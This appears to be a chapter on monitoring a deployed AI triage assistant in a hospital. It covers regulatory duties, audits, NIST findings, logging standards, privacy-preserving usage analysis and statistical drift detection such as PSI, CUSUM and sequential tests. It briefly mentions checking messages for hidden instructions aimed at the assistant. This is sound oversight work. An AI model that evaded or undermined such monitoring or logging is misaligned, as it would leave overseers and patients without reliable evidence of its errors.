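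The manufacturer proposes the 95% figure, but the FDA sees it before authorising the plan. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 contains a similar option, with numerical limits for testing changes the provider planned in advance. Both are checks on changes to the software, so they help less when the patients change but the software stays the same, unless the plan also includes monitoring in ordinary use.

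US rules on monitoring medical devices mostly concern harm. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths within ten working days. A gradual loss of accuracy may go unreported because staff may not realise that the software contributed to a patient's injury.

On 30 September 2025 the FDA requested public comment, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which metrics to use, where the data should come from, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results. In November the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including how to monitor them after release. The FDA said its request contained no proposed or final requirements, so it created no monitoring duty, and manufacturers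 still have to justify their own metrics.

### Federal agencies as users

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, covers AI that federal agencies use themselves. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the assistant could well count as high-impact.

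Agencies must test high-impact AI systems before use and monitor them afterwards. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the setting in which staff use it, as well as harm to performance, security, privacy or civil rights. Agencies had a year to put the memo's minimum practices in place. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

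The memo requires periodic human review, where feasible, but sets no interval. The 2024 memo it replaced required a review at least once a year. An annual review is far too infrequent for an assistant that handles 10,000 messages a day, but the requirement gave outsiders a deadline to check. Under the current memo, an agency that has not reviewed a system for 18 months can argue that its next review is not yet due.

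### A duty without a metric

| Rule | Who monitors | What | How often | Against which metric | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's life; no interval | None named | Provider; authorities on request |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Operation of the system | No interval | Whatever the instructions contain | Provider; authority if there is a risk |
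| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider, alerted by the deployer | Serious incidents | Within 2, 10 or 15 days of each | None; harm triggers the duty | Authority |
| EN 18286 (enquiry draft) | Provider that chooses to follow it | Quality objectives and safety measures | Provider decides | Provider's own indicators and limits | Provider's management; assessors |
| OCC framework | Bank, though the framework creates no duty | Average performance and rare, harmful events | Depends on the use | Bank's own | Bank's management; examiners |
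| FDA change plan | Manufacturer that chooses to have one | Planned changes | At each change | Limits in the plan, which the FDA reviews first | Manufacturer; FDA inspectors |
| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agency | Performance, security and harm to people | "Periodic" | None named | Agency; OMB on request |

The firm numbers in the rules are mostly deadlines, measured in days. A provider can break the law by reporting a death on day 11, but no text in the table sets how many urgent messages the assistant can miss before it becomes unacceptable. The FDA's plans come closest to setting such a limit, because a regulator reviews the manufacturer's limit before the manufacturer relies on it.

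Lawmakers have the same reason as standards committees for leaving out the number, but that reason doesn't explain why most of the rules also leave out the steps for setting and using it. A law could require each provider to state its metric, its baseline, how often it measures and the value at which it will act, and to give this information to its customers. The Commission could include those four fields in its template for the monitoring plan, although providers would not have to follow a voluntary template.

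Another weakness is that patients do not appear in the last column, and other hospitals that use the same assistant learn of a problem only if the provider or an authority tells them. If ten hospitals each notice a few odd misses, only the provider can see a pattern, and it has a commercial reason to delay announcing it.

### What a certificate attests

When regulators don't see the results, buyers often rely on an auditor. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certification body examined an organisation's AI management system and found that it met the standard. It covers a stated scope, which may be a single department or product line. The standard requires the organisation to decide what, how and when to monitor, to audit itself, and to have its managers review the results. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller checks at least once a year.

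ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, which already requires impartiality and forbids certifiers from consulting for their clients. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to have relevant knowledge of AI and specifies how to calculate audit time. An auditor who has never worked with a test set may accept reported results without question, and one with two days to audit a large company can read very few records. Accreditation bodies check certifiers against these standards, but unaccredited companies can also sell certificates, so a buyer should check who accredited the certifier.

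Even a good audit of this kind does not test the product. Suppose the provider has a written procedure to measure the assistant's sensitivity every month, and the March record shows that the assistant caught 48 of 50 urgent messages, or 96%. The auditor records no fault, because the provider followed its procedure and a manager signed the result. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%, so the record is weak evidence that the assistant meets its target. A competent auditor might question the sample size, but would not collect 3,000 urgent messages to measure sensitivity more precisely. The general certification rules also forbid a company to put the certifier's mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself passed.

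Defenders of process standards reply that an auditor can check processes across very different uses. The same auditor can ask a hospital supplier, a bank and a car maker who set the threshold, when they last measured against it and what they did after a failure. No single product test would work for all three. Process evidence also remains useful after an update. A test of version 1 reveals little about version 2, but a release procedure that blocks untested versions protects customers in both cases.

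This is a good reason to audit processes, but not to accept an audit in place of a test. An audit can expose a provider that never measures anything, a common and serious fault, but it may pass one that carefully measures the wrong thing. The hospital should ask for the certificate and its scope, and separately for the latest sensitivity figure and the number of cases it is based on.

EU law often does not require an outside assessor. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only use listed in Annex III that the amendment's recitals identify as a case for outside assessment. Providers of hiring software, for example, assess their own systems. Many medical devices need an outside assessment, so the assistant may face a stricter check as a medical device than as a listed use.

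### A proposal for independent evaluators

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either produce the evidence for their safety claims themselves or choose the firm that does. The September memo compares this with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products. It proposes a federal clearinghouse with four tasks:

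- overseeing the firms that audit AI
- accrediting them against minimum standards
- financing the system through fees that AI companies opt to pay
- assigning an auditor to each audit, so that the developer does not choose

The boldest part of the proposal is to assign auditors rather than let companies choose them. Public companies in the United States must use auditors supervised by an independent board, but they choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please them. An assigned auditor would not lose its next job for reporting bad news. The memo recommends supervised private auditors over a new testing agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in its view, weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

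The memo somewhat understates how much independent checking exists, since the FDA reviews many medical AI products and the federal centre CAISI tests some leading models under voluntary agreements. The opt-in fee is a bigger problem, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers or insurers begin to insist on an audit. Accrediting auditors would also require agreed methods, and benchmarks of bias or refusal that rank the same models differently are a poor basis for deciding which auditors to approve.

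The memo argues mainly for independent testing before release. To cover monitoring as well, the clearinghouse would have to assign repeat audits and give auditors access to deployers' records. Auditors would need more than the developer's software to check the assistant, because the hospital has the messages and the nurses who can judge which were urgent.

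## Planning what to monitor in a deployed system

The rules on monitoring leave nearly every choice of metric to the provider and the hospital, so the two need a plan. Suppose version 2 of the assistant has passed a larger test, catching 3,360 of 3,500 urgent messages (96%, with a 95% interval of 95.3% to 96.6%). Nurses no longer read messages sorted as routine on the day they arrive. They still do so for patients who aren't fluent in the hospital's main language, because the test included too few of their messages. For everyone else, a missed urgent message may now wait a day or more before anyone notices it.

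### Why a good release test isn't enough

The test used messages that patients wrote before version 2 sorted their mail. Rerunning it would not show how patients' messages or nurses' behavior have changed since then, even if the software is the same. Patients may learn that the words "chest pain" bring a fast reply and start adding them. Nurses who have seen few mistakes for months may stop questioning the assistant's drafts. A new maternity clinic may bring in kinds of messages that the test never contained.

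*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-4) gives three reasons to monitor: to confirm that a system works as expected in real use, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in a new setting. The report adds that a model is often part of a larger system that benchmarks don't cover. Security is another reason to monitor. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, so defenders have to keep looking for new attacks.

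### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 is a study of expert opinion. In April and May 2025, CAISI held three online workshops with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Staff from more than ten agencies took part. The organisers took notes but made no recordings. Rao and colleagues also collected 87 papers released by June 2025, and two reviewers sorted excerpts from the notes and papers by theme. Three language models helped draft the themes, which workshop participants then criticised. This process produced six categories of monitoring. The examples on the right are invented.

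| Category | Question | What the hospital could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of urgent messages caught |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of messages sorted within a minute |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often nurses change the assistant's decision |
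| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Messages with hidden instructions to the assistant |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws, standards and policies? | Decisions logged without a version number |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients stop writing |

The most basic gap participants described was a lack of trusted standards or guidelines for monitoring methods and tools. They often did not know what to monitor, how to monitor it, or what to do when they found an anomaly. They also wanted better ways to set baselines and thresholds. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs may arrive late, be expensive to obtain, or never arrive. Other difficulties included logs scattered across several systems, a shortage of qualified staff, and companies' reluctance to share information about incidents.

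This evidence shows that practitioners see these problems, but not how common or serious they are. CAISI restricted the two smaller workshops to people with insight into monitoring, who were likely to agree that monitoring is necessary. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. But they counted individual statements for the workshops and whole papers for the literature, so a few talkative participants could have produced much of the difference. The study did not test any monitoring methods, so the hospital can't use it to learn which ones work.

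### From release metrics to a plan

The hospital can build its plan in six steps:

1. Keep each release metric that someone can still measure.
2. Fix a baseline for it.
3. Choose what to log.
4. Choose which cases people will check.
5. Decide how often to measure and review.
6. Name the person who acts on the result.

Some release metrics are still easy to measure after deployment. Nurses read the whole urgent pile, so they can count the false alarms, 784 on a typical day. Specificity also depends on the total number of routine messages, which the hospital doesn't know exactly because the routine pile contains some urgent messages. This uncertainty hardly matters, because specificity is 92.0% whether the assistant misses 0 or 50 urgent messages a day.

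Sensitivity depends on those hidden messages, so nurses have to keep checking part of the routine pile. The robustness test and the test with five tries don't need live messages, so the provider can repeat them on a fixed set of messages whenever it changes the assistant.

A baseline is useful only if later measurements follow the same method. In the release test, the nurses didn't see the assistant's decisions, but a nurse who knows she is reading the routine pile may find fewer misses because she expects none. The hospital should therefore spend the first month of live use measuring a second baseline with its monitoring method. With each baseline, it should record the counts, dates, rating guide and software versions. A summer baseline may be a poor guide to January, when many more patients write about flu.

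### Which messages the nurses check

Suppose the nurses can check 200 messages a day from the routine pile, and the assistant only just meets its target, so that ten of the 9,026 messages there are urgent. A random sample of 200 would include one of these urgent messages about once every five days.

Nurses can use the assistant's own scores to decide which messages to sample. Suppose the 1,000 routine-pile messages with the highest scores, the borderline cases, contain seven of the day's ten misses. Nurses can take more of their sample from this group and then weight the results to estimate the total number of misses. The table compares three ways to divide the 200-message sample. The last column gives the standard error, the typical error in the estimated number of misses per day.

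| Daily sample | Misses found in 30 days | Standard error of estimated daily misses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | About 7 | 3.9 |
| 150 borderline, 50 others | About 32 | 4.2 |
| 70 borderline, 130 others | About 16 | 3.1 |

Concentrating on borderline messages finds the most misses, which helps explain why the assistant makes them. But it gives the worst estimate of the total, because each miss found among the other 8,026 messages then counts as about 160 misses. The third option is the best compromise if the hospital's main aim is to estimate sensitivity. Sampling only borderline messages would be a serious mistake, because nurses would never find an urgent message that the assistant marked as routine with high confidence.

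To keep the ratings blind, the hospital can mix in 50 messages from the urgent pile. If two nurses each spend a minute on every message, the 250 messages take just over eight hours of staff time a day. Reading the whole routine pile once would take about 150 hours.

Complaints are easier to collect but biased. A workshop participant pointed out that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. The hospital should investigate every complaint about a late reply, but it can't treat the number of complaints as an error rate.

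### How often to measure, and who acts

Workshop participants asked how often to monitor, and whether to do it on a schedule or in response to particular events. The hospital needs to do both. It should repeat the fixed tests after every change to the assistant, and review the plan when a new clinic opens or a flu season begins.

Between such events, the right interval depends on how quickly harm and evidence accumulate. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, the assistant would miss ten more urgent messages a day, or 300 a month. The sample is too small to estimate sensitivity precisely each day, so the hospital should also watch faster signals, such as the size of the urgent pile. A sudden drop from 974 messages to 700 would justify a closer look that afternoon, though it wouldn't prove that sensitivity had fallen.

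Each metric also needs a named person, and a deputy, with the authority to respond. If a weekly chart goes to a committee of twelve, each member may assume that someone else has read it. For the most serious failures, they must have the authority, even at night or on a Sunday, to return to same-day reading of the routine pile.

### What the logs should record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Two draft standards explain how. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side, and prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. Neither standard was final in June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*), so details may still change.

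The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If a message arrives and the assistant never sorts it, the missing decision is an event. The logs have to help people identify risks and unplanned changes that affect compliance, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 in iTeh Standards' catalogue makes risk the basis for choosing events. It groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

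- operation, such as a software error or an unusual input
- automated monitoring, such as signs of model drift or an attack
- human oversight, such as a nurse overriding a decision

The technical documentation has to justify the choice of events, recommend how often to monitor them, and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. If an assistant silently stopped logging on its busiest day, it would leave no evidence from the day when mistakes were most likely. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so the hospital should expect to revise its first list.

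How long to keep logs depends on how long harm takes to appear. The Act requires deployers to keep them for at least six months. Under prEN 18229-1, if the possible harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Suppose the assistant marks a message about a breast lump as routine, the reply comes late, and a doctor diagnoses advanced cancer eight months later. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could no longer establish what the assistant had done.

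Keeping everything for years would create its own risks. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technical association VDE, the ISO/IEC draft limits long-term storage to logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes. The hospital could therefore keep a short record of each decision for years and delete bulky technical data much sooner.

Under prEN 18229-1, traceability includes the ability to verify from the logs that the system operated in line with the version placed on the market. The label "version 2" is too coarse for the assistant, because the provider can change the model, the prompt (its standing instructions) or a connected tool separately. A useful log entry might look like this.

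| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 January 2027, 08:32:07, with time zone |
| Message | Random code that links to the patient's record |
| Event | Sorted as routine |
| Score and cut-off | 0.4%; cut-off 1% |
| Model | Exact version, not just the product name |
| Prompt | Number 14 |
| Tools and data | Record search 3.2; drug list of 4 January |
| Human action | Nurse moved the message to urgent at 14:10 |

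The provider should keep the full text of every numbered prompt. If misses rise in the week of 11 January and the logs show that prompt 14 replaced prompt 13 on the 12th, the hospital can ask the provider to sort the same messages again with each prompt. If the results differ, the prompt is the likely cause. Without the prompt number in the logs, the provider could truthfully reply that the hospital was still using version 2, and the hospital might not learn that the prompt had changed.

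The parts of a log entry may come from different companies' computers. Rao and colleagues identify fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. The random message code lets engineers join the parts. When another company hosts the model, the provider should also send it the same small set of messages every day to detect unannounced changes.

### Studying use without reading every message

The most informative log would contain every patient's full message, but this is also the most private data the hospital could store. Even without names, a time, a clinic and a rare disease may identify a patient, and removing those details too may hide why a message was urgent. The hospital has to let a few authorised nurses read real messages for its daily sample, but it can study broader patterns of use without anyone reading them.

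Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool for this from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It works in five stages:

1. For each conversation, a model extracts attributes such as the topic, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software converts the topics into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and groups them into clusters.
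3. The tool discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
5. The tool arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Anthropic ran both tests itself, and artificial conversations may be tidier than real ones. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, a type of coordinated misuse that is invisible in any single conversation.

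A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, the hospital could analyse a month's 300,000 messages for about $150. It might discover that patients had begun to ask about a new weight-loss drug, a subject missing from the test set. But the tool could not measure sensitivity, because it groups messages by subject and cannot identify which ones the assistant sorted wrongly. The minimum cluster size also removes rare cases, which may be the most dangerous.

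Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from this kind of summary. *Urania* (2025) presents an alternative based on *differential privacy*, which sets a formal limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. It builds its summaries from keywords that many conversations share, so a keyword that only three patients use is unlikely to appear.

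Accuracy is harder to check when nobody can read the original conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use the tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. The results were sensitive to the wording of the questions, and errors were hard to catch. The groups first tried their questions on a public set of conversations, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude use. The hospital can check accuracy more easily because authorised nurses can compare a sample of its own messages with the categories.

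### What each organisation can see

Three organisations share responsibility for the assistant: the company that developed the underlying model, the provider that built the assistant on it, and the hospital. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and tells them. For example, Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their Clio results. If the assistant used Claude through a business account, an analysis like theirs would have contained none of the hospital's messages.

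| Organisation | What it can measure | What it cannot see | What its contract should make it pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model changes, outages, misuse across its customers | Which messages were urgent; what happened to patients | Exact model versions, known faults, advance notice of changes and withdrawals |
| Provider of the assistant | Scores, prompts, tool versions, differences between hospitals | Nurses' judgements, unless the hospital shares them | Readable logs, notice of every change, faults found at other hospitals |
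| Hospital | True urgency, nurses' corrections, delays, harm | Changes inside the model or the assistant | Misses by patient group, examples without identifying details, incidents |

The provider has contracts with both the hospital and the model developer, so it has to obtain the developer's notices and forward them to the hospital. A contract could require 30 days' notice of a new model and a period in which the old and new versions sort the same messages. Notice on the day of the change would leave the hospital no time to measure a new baseline.

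Privacy law may prevent the hospital from sending full messages to the provider. The hospital can usually still send counts, such as "12 of 240 urgent messages missed among patients over 75", along with the version numbers. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft allows third parties access to logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and later deletion. The contract should include these terms too.

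Some use is invisible to all three organisations. If a nurse pastes a patient's message into a chatbot on her own phone, neither the hospital nor the provider has a log of it. Workshop participants described the same problem with employees' personal accounts. The hospital can use an anonymous survey to ask staff about such use and find out what the approved assistant lacks.

### A monitoring plan for the hospital

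The plan below has one row for each metric. The hospital chose the limits, and it will fill in the missing baselines during the first month.

| Metric | Baseline or limit | Data | How often | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% at release; at least 95% | Daily sample of 250 messages, rated blind by two nurses | Weekly review, monthly estimate | Clinical safety lead |
| Sensitivity by age and language group | At least 95% in each | The same sample, plus all messages from patients not fluent in the main language | Monthly | Clinical safety lead |
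| Specificity | 92%; at least 92% | Nurses' decisions on the urgent pile | Daily | Nurse manager |
| Positive predictive value by group | About 20% overall; no limit | Nurses' decisions on the urgent pile | Monthly | Nurse manager |
| Missed emergencies | Review every case | Sample, complaints, staff reports | On discovery | Doctor on duty |
| Urgent messages answered within four hours | At least 98% | Message and reply times | Hourly | Shift leader |
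| Decisions that nurses change | First month | Logs of human actions | Weekly | Nurse manager |
| Unsafe draft replies | First month | Automated judge, checked against nurses' labels | Weekly | Clinical safety lead |
| Sensitivity lost to typing errors | No more than 7 points | Fixed test set | After every change | Provider's test lead |
| Urgent messages caught on all five tries | First month | Fixed test set | After every change | Provider's test lead |
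| Messages sorted within one minute | At least 99.9% | Automatic logs | Continuously | IT engineer on call |
| Suspected attempts to manipulate the assistant | Review every case | Security alerts and staff reports | Daily | IT security lead |
| Decisions without full version details | None | Automatic logs | Daily | Provider's release manager |
| New subjects in patients' messages | First month | Aggregate analysis without names or full texts | Monthly | Clinical safety lead |

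## Detecting a decline in live data

Once the monitoring plan is running, the hospital gets new figures every day, and most of them change for no important reason. The urgent pile might hold 974 messages on Tuesday and 1,010 on Wednesday with the same assistant and the same patients. The hospital needs rules for deciding when a difference is too large or too persistent to be chance. It must also check separately whether the assistant is making more mistakes.

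*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets in which 91% got worse over time, but warns that this figure isn't an estimate of how many tools in use will get worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

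### Inputs, outputs and correct answers

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

| What changes | Example at the hospital | What the hospital can see without judging any messages |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A maternity clinic opens, and more messages concern pregnancy | Subjects, lengths and languages of messages |
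| Outputs | The urgent pile grows from 974 to 1,148 messages a day | Size of the pile; the assistant's scores |
| Relation between input and correct answer | After a drug recall, a routine question about the drug becomes urgent | Nothing |

A change in inputs may be harmless. If the assistant handles messages about pregnancy as well as it handles the rest, its sensitivity stays the same.

A change in outputs can have several explanations. A flu outbreak that doubled the share of urgent messages to 4% would raise the urgent pile to 1,148 messages with no change in the assistant's sensitivity or specificity. A fall in specificity from 92% to 90.2% would produce a pile of about the same size with no increase in truly urgent messages. Nurses who read the pile can tell these cases apart, because it would contain 380 truly urgent messages in the outbreak and only 190 after the fall in specificity.

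*Concept drift*, as Dolin and colleagues call a change in the relation between input and correct answer, is the only kind of change that always alters which answers are correct. It is also the hardest to see, because after the recall patients may send the same messages as before and the assistant may sort them as before. Every chart of inputs and outputs would then look normal while patients waited for a reply.

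### Comparing new data with the baseline

Banks often use the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether the people applying for credit have changed. The analyst divides the data into groups and compares each group's share with its share in the baseline:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Suppose 50% of the hospital's messages used to concern appointments, 30% medicines and 20% symptoms, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

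(0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) + 0 + (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06.

The usual rule of thumb is that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25 as the threshold for a large change, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, gives 0.2. The hospital's value of 0.06 would therefore raise no alarm, although patients now send 3,000 messages a day about symptoms, up from 2,000.

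The index does not measure errors. If the assistant catches 95% of urgent messages on every subject, its sensitivity stays at 95% when the mix of subjects changes. After the drug recall, sensitivity could fall to 90% while each subject's share of messages stayed the same, giving a PSI of zero.

The fixed alarm lines also don't depend on sample size. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) gives the range of index values to expect by chance when nothing has changed. With three groups, the index then exceeds 5.99 × (1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. For two samples of 100 messages, this limit is 0.12, so an index of 0.06 could easily be chance. For a day's 10,000 messages and a baseline of 300,000, the limit is 0.0006, so 0.06 is almost certainly a real change.

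A *two-sample test* makes this kind of calculation directly. For a share, such as the share of messages marked urgent, the test statistic is

z = (new share − old share) ÷ √(p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m)),

where p is the share in both samples combined. If the assistant marks 1,040 of 10,000 messages as urgent, compared with 9.74% of the 300,000 in the baseline, z is about 2.2. Chance would produce a difference this large on about 3% of days. With so many messages, even trivial changes can pass the test. The formula also treats messages as independent, although patients may write about different things on Mondays and Saturdays, so the hospital should compare Mondays with Mondays.

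Other tests compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, could compare this week's urgency scores with last month's. For text, software can turn each message into a list of numbers, and the maximum mean discrepancy test can compare this week's lists with last month's. Dolin and colleagues warn that such tests need larger samples as the number of dimensions (here, the length of each list) grows.

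They propose two further tests that measure performance itself, which require knowing the correct answers. One tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount since the baseline, and the other whether it is now below a fixed minimum. Both assume that performance is acceptable unless there is strong evidence otherwise, which a small sample rarely provides. A monthly report of "no significant decline" based on 50 urgent messages therefore does not show that sensitivity is above 95%, as the provider had to prove in the release test.

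### Small changes that persist

A *control chart* plots a measurement over time with limits around its normal value, often three standard deviations away. Suppose the urgent pile averages 974 messages with a standard deviation of 30, so the limits are 884 and 1,064. The chart detects a sudden collapse quickly but is slow to detect a small decline. If the average fell by 30 messages, the pile would drop below 884 only about once in 44 days.

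A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. To detect a fall, the analyst updates a running total each day:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + baseline − today's value − allowance).

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings of half a standard deviation for the allowance and four standard deviations for the alarm threshold, which are 15 and 120 messages here. A matching total detects increases.

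| Day | Urgent pile | Change in total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | +9 | 9 |
| 2 | 930 | +29 | 38 |
| 3 | 965 | −6 | 32 |
| 4 | 925 | +34 | 66 |
| 5 | 940 | +19 | 85 |
| 6 | 955 | +4 | 89 |
| 7 | 920 | +39 | 128: alarm |

None of these days came close to the ordinary chart's limit of 884.

Engineers compare charts by their *average run length*, the average time until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The figures below assume that daily values are independent and follow a bell curve.

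| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits at three standard deviations | 370 days | 44 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at four standard deviations | 168 days | 8 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at five standard deviations | 465 days | 10 days |

In a trial at two British hospital trusts, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026) ran old chest X-rays through two commercial AI products to simulate live monitoring. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, a CUSUM compared the number of positive AI results with the number expected from patients' age and sex. The researchers set each alarm limit by simulation so that a stable product would trigger it about 5% of the time.

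On 898 X-rays from one site, the output of the two AI products was stable for most findings, but one product triggered alarms for three findings and the other for one. The researchers did not correct for running many charts, so some of these alarms may be due to chance. They also had no correct diagnoses to compare the output with, so an alarm showed only that the output had changed. The second site's results are missing because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the team extracted the data too late. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

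### How long it takes to notice more misses

The hospital needs people to judge messages so that it can learn about errors. A fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% would double the number of urgent messages among the 9,000 or so marked routine each day, from 10 to 20. Nurses who read a random 200 of those 9,000 each day would find an urgent one every two or three days on average, instead of every four or five.

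Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of messages that nurses must read is

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is 0.11% and p₁ is 0.22%, the shares of the routine pile that are urgent before and after the fall. The result is about 7,300 messages, or 36 days of reading. An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that nurses can't find half a miss, gives 41 days. The hospital would then raise the alarm if the nurses had found at least 15 misses, when they would expect nine at 95% sensitivity and 18 at 90%. In five weeks, the fall would add about 350 missed messages.

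Reading more of the borderline messages shortens the wait. If nurses read 70 of the 1,000 borderline messages, which contain seven of the ten daily misses, and 130 of the other 8,026, the weighted estimate is

estimated daily misses = (1,000 ÷ 70) × borderline misses found per day + (8,026 ÷ 130) × other misses found per day.

Without this reweighting, a sample with many borderline messages would make the assistant look far worse than it is. The table shows how long it takes to detect the decline under each way of dividing the 200 messages, assuming that misses double in both groups.

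| Daily sample | Share of misses among the 1,000 borderline messages | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | Makes no difference | 36 |
| 70 borderline, 130 others | 70% | 23 |
| 150 borderline, 50 others | 70% | 42 |
| 103 borderline, 97 others | 90% | 14 |

The gain depends on how well the scores identify likely mistakes and on still sampling enough of the other messages. If all ten extra misses were among messages the assistant confidently marked as routine, the 70/130 sample would need about 28 days, and the 150/50 sample about 59.

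*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a more refined way of choosing which cases to label. The method divided cases into groups, sampled uncertain cases more often within each group, and weighted each sampled case to correct for its chance of selection. On a private dataset of 342,035 cases with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 3,000 random ones. Gains elsewhere ranged from less than twofold to about ninefold.

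With 2,500 labels on the private dataset, the method did slightly worse than drawing uncertain cases without groups. But on a small breast cancer dataset, that simpler approach did somewhat worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to errors, and adding the groups corrected this. The researchers simulated monitoring on existing data and measured how precise the estimates were, so the results don't show how quickly a live system would raise an alarm.

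The hospital can also use later events in place of a nurse's judgement. For example, it could count patients who visit its emergency department within two days of sending a message marked routine. This requires few resources but misses patients who go elsewhere or stay at home. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that outcomes become misleading once staff act on a system's output. If a nurse answers an urgent message quickly and the patient recovers, the outcome makes a correct decision look like a false alarm. The hospital's definition of urgency avoids this problem because it excludes hindsight.

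### Looking at the results every day

The 41-day test keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5% only if the hospital runs it once, at the end. If a safety lead repeats an ordinary test every morning and acts on the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall risk rises well above 5%.

A *sequential test* lets the hospital check the results every day. The score starts at 1, and the hospital updates it daily by comparing how likely that day's result is at 90% sensitivity and at 95%. For a random sample of 200, it multiplies the score by 0.8 each day and doubles it for every miss found, so a day with one miss turns a score of 1 into 1.6. The hospital raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If sensitivity is still 95%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks.

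If sensitivity is 90% from the start, the score takes five to six weeks on average to reach 20, so the test is no faster than the fixed one for a decline of this size. But if sensitivity were 80%, the alarm would come after about nine days, whereas with the fixed test the hospital would have to wait until day 41.

This test is slow to detect a decline that follows a long good period. After 100 good days, the score would typically be about 0.001, and a new decline would first have to bring it back up to 1. The hospital can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the test into a form of CUSUM. The test then loses its lifetime guarantee, because a CUSUM chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. The hospital has to choose the alarm level by how many months should pass between false alarms.

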